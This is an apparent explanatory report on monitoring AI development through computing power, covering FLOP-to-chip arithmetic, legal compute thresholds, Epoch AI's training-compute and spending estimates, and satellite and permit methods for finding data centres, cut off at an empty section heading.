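# Monitoring AI Development Through Computing Power: What Can Be Detected and What Cannot

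## What AI compute is and how a monitor would use it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest AI models need so much compute that a developer has to fill a building with specialised chips and run them for months. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed monitoring the chips, and the buildings that house them, to learn who is developing advanced AI, how large the projects are and whether the developers follow the rules. The monitor might be a national regulator, an international body under a treaty, an intelligence agency, or a research group that works from public information.

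The proposal relies on large computations needing hardware, floor space and electricity, in amounts a monitor can estimate roughly with a few lines of arithmetic. Datasets and code are harder to track because they fit on a disk and can cross a border in seconds.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a network, a computer runs a batch of examples through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this with new batches for weeks. The work is mostly multiplication and addition, and many processors can share it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images on screens, suit it well, and researchers began to train large networks on them around 2010 to 2012. Today's AI chips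 descend from GPUs, and the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the common standard for comparison.

A cluster is a group of chips with network links fast enough for them to work on one task. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the word more loosely, for any set of machines that works as a single system, even across several places. They add that developers usually keep the chips close together, because communication over distance makes the work less efficient. A data centre is the building or campus that supplies clusters with power, cooling and network connections. Many developers rent machines in data centres run by cloud companies, so a monitor that finds a data centre still has to find out whose work its chips are doing.

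The same chips do several kinds of work over the life of a model. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text, images or other data, usually by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both are forms of training, and a training run is one computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs for its users. The boundary between training and inference is blurry, because reinforcement learning also involves running the model repeatedly to generate the attempts.

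### From operations to chips to megawatts

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total compute is given in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, just under 10^15. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that peak, so a chip with twice the peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents. The conversion covers only arithmetic, but memory and network links also limit training speed, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can train at different speeds.

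The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula with which developers can calculate the compute behind a model. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, by the peak speed of each chip, and by the average utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Turned around, the same formula gives the number of chips that a run of a known size needs:

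chips = total FLOP / (seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

A developer might want to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which several laws begin to apply, in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts fail during a long run. At 30% utilisation, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days and would need more than 10,000 years to complete the run. Finishing in 100 days therefore takes about 39,000 H100-equivalents.

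The chip count roughly determines how much electricity the run needs. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or roughly 1 kilowatt including the processors, memory and network equipment around it. The run therefore needs about 39 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the electricity that a data centre supplies to its computers. The site would draw more than that from the grid because of cooling and other overhead.

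This estimate depends on the assumptions. The Commission's worked examples put utilisation at 50%, which would cut the run to about 23,000 chips and 23 MW. A run twice as long needs half as many chips, and newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a run of 10^26 FLOP uses less electricity every few years. Someone who knows only the size of a run can estimate the facility behind it to within a factor of two or three. Estimating the run from the facility is just as imprecise, and it shows only what a developer could have trained there, because the 39,000 chips may have spent the 100 days on something else.

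A developer can also calculate its compute without counting chips. For a common type of large language model, the Commission approximates compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model trains on. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Outsiders can use this formula only if the developer has published both numbers.

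Legal rules partly determine what counts toward the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer checking whether its model meets the threshold for the most advanced models must count pretraining, fine-tuning (later training for particular purposes) and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It may leave out model evaluations, exploratory research that yields only lessons for the staff, the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, and the training of auxiliary models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. Because all of this work uses chips, a monitor who measured every operation in a data centre would get a number larger than the legal one, and would need the developer's records to find the difference.

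### The case for watching compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, set out the argument most fully in February 2024. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are intangible, many people can use them at once, and copying them costs almost nothing. Compute differs from them in four ways.

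AI compute is detectable because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold a chip or a government can block its sale, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds, so others can measure, report and verify amounts of compute. A few companies also dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

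Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let a government see what developers are doing, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. Monitoring belongs to the first of these powers, which they call visibility. For visibility, they discuss estimates from public information, compulsory reports from developers and cloud companies, an international registry of AI chips, and ways of monitoring workloads without exposing private data. They do not endorse all of these, and they differ widely among themselves on which would be desirable.

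The argument for monitoring compute gained force as AI's use of compute grew. According to a summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from the few organisations that can afford it, so a monitor has to follow only those few.

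Heim and colleagues list the weak points of monitoring compute. Better algorithms and better chips steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. This is less of a problem for a monitor who cares about the most advanced models of the day, because the leading developers will go on using the most compute. But a monitor who cares about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help to make a weapon, will eventually be unable to detect it, because building such a model takes less compute each year. Some specialised models were small to begin with, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. It took less than 10^23 FLOP, at most about a hundredth of the compute of general models like GPT-4. A rule that caught it would also catch many harmless models of the same size.

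There are also objections of principle, because records of who computes what could leak commercial secrets or personal information, and control over compute could entrench governments and companies that already hold power. Heim and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing out of any scheme because of these risks. They also acknowledge that several of them worked at OpenAI, which develops the models in question, and say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

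### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used compute mainly to set thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. Governments have chosen two main values, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

The lower threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the guidelines, a developer should estimate this figure before a large pretraining run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the amount to two significant figures and explaining the method. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. Otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*,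 it has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter documentation duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, uses the higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broad, general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and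 follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models, by default every three months. Only these larger companies face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with little revenue has few duties, even if its training run is very large.

New York has nearly the same rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's threshold and revenue test but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register by that date through a portal that the state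 has already opened. The statute requires them to disclose company names, addresses, owners and contact persons there but not compute, though the new state office that runs the scheme can ask for more. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, equal to roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report its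 existence, location and total computing power. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The formula turns these thresholds into facilities. The figures below assume a run of 100 days, 30% utilisation and 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent.

| Training compute | Legal use | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: indicates a general-purpose model | 39 | 0.04 MW |
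| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 3,900 | 3.9 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California; New York from 2027; rescinded US order | 39,000 | 39 MW |

All these rules rely mainly on self-reporting. The developer estimates its own compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and tells the authorities. Neither California's law nor New York's requires it to state how many operations it used or where the chips are.

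Regulators have some means of checking. The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Some of these went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. From the start of 2027, an Illinois law adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

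These powers work on companies that a regulator already knows about. The Commission may designate a model whose developer failed to notify it, but first it has to learn that the model exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

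### What a monitor would have to do

To check these reports, or to notice a developer who never sent one, a monitor must find the facilities, account for the chips, and learn what the chips are doing. Each task supplies a different part of the formula.

A monitor can find data centres large enough to matter from satellite images, power connections, building permits and similar evidence. It uses this evidence mainly to estimate a site's IT power, which limits the number of chips inside. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a 39 MW site cannot hold many more than 39,000 H100-equivalents. The method misses small data centres because their buildings do not stand out.

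A monitor can also account for chips starting at the factories. If a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, a monitor could in principle add up what they produce, follow the sales, and compare the total with the chips that operators have reported. Reported chips are called declared compute, and the rest are undeclared compute. The count gives the number of chips and their peak speed, including chips in buildings too small to notice. Its weakness is the chain of custody. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of smuggling and tampering before installation. It also points out that a developer can rent capacity in another country, where a monitor may learn little about who is using the hardware from checks on its location and shipment.

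The remaining terms, running time and utilisation, depend on what happens inside the data centre, as does whether the work counts as training at all. Heim and colleagues note that operators already know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. A cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model typically reads its data from local storage. Learning more requires examining the computation itself, which developers and governments guard closely because it can expose trade secrets or military work. The board mentions devices that would measure chips' energy use and communication and report the results in a tamper-resistant form, as well as chips with built-in verification functions. Expert estimates of the effort needed to make the built-in functions satisfy rival states range from two years and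 tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

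## How much compute frontier projects use: estimates from public information

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to develop their models, so outsiders have to estimate it from public information such as technical papers, executives' remarks, leaked budgets and the models' test scores. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, does much of this work. Its database covers more than 3,500 models, the oldest from 1950.

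### Estimating a run from outside

When a developer has published enough detail, the best method is to count the arithmetic operations. The 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D comes from the two passes that training makes through the network, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models P includes only the active parameters. An outsider who knows the total size but not the active share can overestimate the compute several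 times over.

Outsiders can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation in large runs is typically between 30% and 50%, so a wrong guess within that range changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. The chip count and duration can introduce larger errors, because for many commercial models they come only from second-hand reports. The usual estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on such reports.

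A model's test scores can help estimate its training compute even when its hardware is unknown. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is published, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for some models and predicted it from the others. The predictions missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. The method does not work for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because part of their score comes from compute used after training.

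Each estimate in the database has an error band set by its confidence label. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a speculative estimate. The band around its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, from below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk to above California's threshold. Elsewhere, Epoch AI treats the GPT-4 figure as somewhat firmer, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how accurate it is.

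Errors of this size matter most near a legal threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for every public model above 10^25 FLOP and found 33. It found another 22 that its researchers believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. A regulator with only public information would have been unable to settle those 22 cases, or 40% of the total.

The two estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, show how much results can differ between methods. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on test scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI worked from the hardware. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 30% utilisation, those ranges give between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The first estimate is below the 10^26 threshold, while almost all of the second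 range is above it.

### The largest runs and their growth

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published model size and data |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 0.9 to 4.2 × 10^26 | Test scores, or cluster size and duration |
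| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available chips, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Summary figure only |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Reasoning about OpenAI's priorities, no figure |

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The estimate for Grok 4 is only slightly higher, because xAI used a similar amount of pretraining and put much of the extra effort into reinforcement learning. An Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the summary predates the biggest data centres of late 2026, and a developer may have completed a larger run since.

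GPT-5 broke the pattern in which each generation of GPT used around 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows. New reinforcement-learning methods then made extra post-training very effective, and OpenAI applied them to a smaller model. Doing the same to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have needed more time, experiments and high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had while rivals were overtaking it. Because the size of GPT-4.5 is so uncertain, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 used more or less than 10^26 operations.

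Growth is steadier over a longer period. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The growth came from more chips, better chips and longer runs. Run length will probably be the first of these to stop growing. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which waiting longer for a model stops making economic sense. To keep up the pace, developers would then need larger clusters or would have to spread a run over several clusters.

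For the newest models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, public evidence is better suited to setting an upper limit on training compute than to estimating it. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and development (R&D). Half of that fleet, running for 100 days at 30% utilisation, would perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken a little under half of this R&D capacity, so it was within OpenAI's means at the start of 2026. The company also planned to triple its spending on compute over the year. Capacity figures cannot be used to tell whether OpenAI did one large run or hundreds of small ones.

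### Compute outside the final run

All of these figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers also use compute to run experiments at many scales, test which ideas still work on larger models, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. Afterward, they need compute to serve the model to users.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. OpenAI's investor documents, reported by *The Information* and *The New York Times*, listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute whose cost the company was spreading over several years. Assuming OpenAI spread that cost over two years, research compute came to $2 billion and all R&D compute to $5 billion. The final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo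 cost about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending and about 7% of the total. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested whether this pattern was particular to one company in one year. They used the accounts that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, and compared reported R&D spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for each company's released models. The final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could estimate only as between $5 million and $51 million.

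The table combines those results with spending figures that Epoch AI collected from accounts and press reports, and with Tom's Hardware's reading of Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last column covers slightly different periods from the others.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
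|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

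Anthropic's 2025 figures rest on projections that journalists obtained late in the year. The 2026 figures are firmer because the $8.95 billion total comes from the prospectus, though Tom's Hardware estimated part of the breakdown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* also reports the total. OpenAI moved the other way and split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes leaked accounts that are roughly consistent with that split. Of OpenAI's R&D spending that year, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. Its cost of revenue, which includes serving customers, was $7.5 billion.

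Spending is an imperfect measure of operations because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments and after failed jobs. A dollar of research therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training. The correction would have to be very large to change the result. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used their chips three times as efficiently as the rest of its R&D, the 9.6% of spending that went to those runs would have bought about 24% of the operations.

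A rule that covers only the final run therefore misses most of what a developer does with its chips. A company could keep every model just below 10^26 FLOP while its experiments used several times that amount in a year. The European guidelines close only part of the gap, because they leave out exploratory research, which is probably the largest item. Some of the omission is deliberate, since these laws target models that people may use or steal, and a small experiment produces no such model. But experiments produce the knowledge that makes the final run work, and a rival that acquires this knowledge could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Because spending is divided this way, a monitor who checks a random large cluster on a random day is more likely to find it running experiments or serving users than finishing a frontier model.

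### The world stock of AI compute

By January 2026, companies had sold AI chips totaling more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. Five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI) had access to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their individual figures are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so monitoring only them would probably miss more than half of it.

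The stock is growing quickly, but more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. The total stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. If that rate held through 2026, the stock would approach 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Training runs cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely while the supply of chips grows only about 2.5-fold, because each new run takes a larger share of the stock.

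A run of 10^26 FLOP, large enough to be of legal interest, needs 39,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, only about a quarter of one percent of the world's stock in January 2026. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If all of its chips worked on one run at 30% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. Meta expects its Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

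These totals are based on manufacturers' published peak speeds, and Epoch AI describes the result as an imperfect proxy for real performance. Peak speed and real performance differ most for inference. Running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and newer chips improve on both. By a measure that accounts for both, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

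### Why the same ability needs less compute each year

The same amount of training compute produces a better model every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rate from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, though the range allows for about a year and a half to nearly four years. Predicting text is a narrow test, and the rate for a particular skill could be quite different.

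Better post-training comes on top of this. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of 10. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. The estimate rests on limited data, and the factor varies by benchmark. It also covers only the final training run and leaves out the many experiments it took to develop the methods.

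In distillation, a developer trains its model to reproduce answers collected from a stronger model, which teaches it much of what the stronger model learned using far more compute. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax's totals don't include the compute used to train Claude, so a monitor that measured MiniMax's run correctly would still underestimate the resulting model's capabilities. The compute saved by distillation is hard to measure, since developers who distil a rival's model have little reason to publish the details.

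Together, these methods help cheaper models catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) reached the level in cybersecurity, which matters more for safety rules, that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These time lags also reflect other causes, such as larger budgets at the companies catching up.

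Developers and users can also get better performance from a reasoning model after training, because its answers tend to improve when it uses more compute per question. This compute does not add to the training total. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Training compute was a better guide to what a model could do when all developers used it in roughly the same way.

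### The dispute over compute as a proxy

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones, and that the thresholds governments had chosen would probably fail to reduce risk. Almost no model in use at the time reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it did not address harms that AI was already causing. If governments insist on thresholds, Hooker recommended adjusting them as the distribution of new models changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

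Lennart Heim, one of the main proponents of compute governance, and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk and should not determine by itself which precautions a developer must take. They defend it as a first filter to identify models whose abilities should then be evaluated. Compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it before training begins, others can check it, and a threshold exempts the many small developers who never come near it. Tests of ability are more informative, but they require a finished or partly finished model.

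Events since 2024 have given Hooker's side more examples. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the very largest runs were growing much faster. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to how the leading models rank in ability.

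By outside estimates, nearly all of the flagship models that the American companies released up to mid-2025 lie above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it would have caught them regardless of how they rank against one another. Small models are a harder test. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models with considerable skill in mathematics and programming, but training them probably took less compute than the threshold. The European presumption would miss them unless the Commission designated them on other grounds.

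Some of the evidence in this dispute is circular. Outsiders inferred some models' compute from their test scores, so those estimates cannot show that compute predicts test scores. Epoch AI warns users in its documentation to exclude such entries from analyses of that relationship. The affected models include many of the leading commercial ones, for which independent estimates would be most useful.

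A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Based on trends in early 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If regulators raise the threshold to limit the number of models it covers, they will stop scrutinizing models as capable as those that worried them when they first set it.

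## Finding data centres from outside: satellite, power and permit studies

An outside observer who cannot learn the size of a training run from its developer can start by studying the data centre instead. Companies build large AI data centres in one or two years, often on empty land. These sites need a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Observers can learn much less about small sites, so a monitor could miss training runs at sites too small to identify from outside.

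### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI has done most of the public work in this area. Its older list of GPU clusters relied mostly on press reports and company statements. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, describes its switch to satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* explains the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The researchers usually start with a clue, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. For example, after *The New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they read that some were in Madison County. They looked through images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some data centres by accident, as when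 they came across ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain boxes along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with electrical equipment. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, where the cables coming out are the only visible sign of it.

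The cooling units also provide the main estimate of size, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. On images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, the researchers can count the fans on each unit. They collected the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products and fitted curves that relate the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space to the heat it can remove. The estimate then follows from a short formula:

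IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. But cooling capacity can be much higher than the power a building uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each finished building on the site 79 MW of IT power, well under half the towers' capacity.

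American authorities normally require an air quality permit for a data centre because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit gives the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough of them to carry the full load, so their total capacity provides a second estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites now install much less backup. Applications may also contain blueprints, the address and the number of planned buildings, but the named owner may be an obscure holding company. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that stay hidden behind such companies for as long as possible, including one called Wildcat LLC that belonged to Meta. Many places outside the United States publish no permits.

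Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing a data centre's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. When it lacks better data on a server, it estimates the power per chip by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74. An H100 would then need about 1.2 kilowatts, slightly more than the round figure of 1 kilowatt.

The researchers usually infer the type of chip from what the owner had bought by the time the site opened, assuming that chips are installed about three months after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. They then compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice the usual figure of 989 trillion, which is for 16-bit numbers.

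The type of chip an analyst infers can affect an estimate of a data centre's compute more than the site's power does. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who knew a Chinese data centre's power but assumed it used American chips could overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

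Horinger is also a good test of the method in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI used the cooling units to estimate a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The site's substation can carry 304 MW and its backup generators can supply 230 MW, so the three figures are within about a third of one another. Epoch AI also assumed that only about 76% of the racks held equipment, the reported rate for the surrounding area.

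Epoch AI looked for signs in the satellite images that buildings were running. A spinning fan leaves coloured smears because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, water vapour hung over some towers of Building 1, while Building 4 had no vapour and still had a crane above it. By May, the fans of Building 4 were turning and cars stood in front of it, and Epoch AI counted it as operational. Cooling equipment also helped distinguish likely AI halls from others. Workers cleared three zones at the same time in 2023, but only two later received enough cooling for AI chips.

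### How far off the estimates can be

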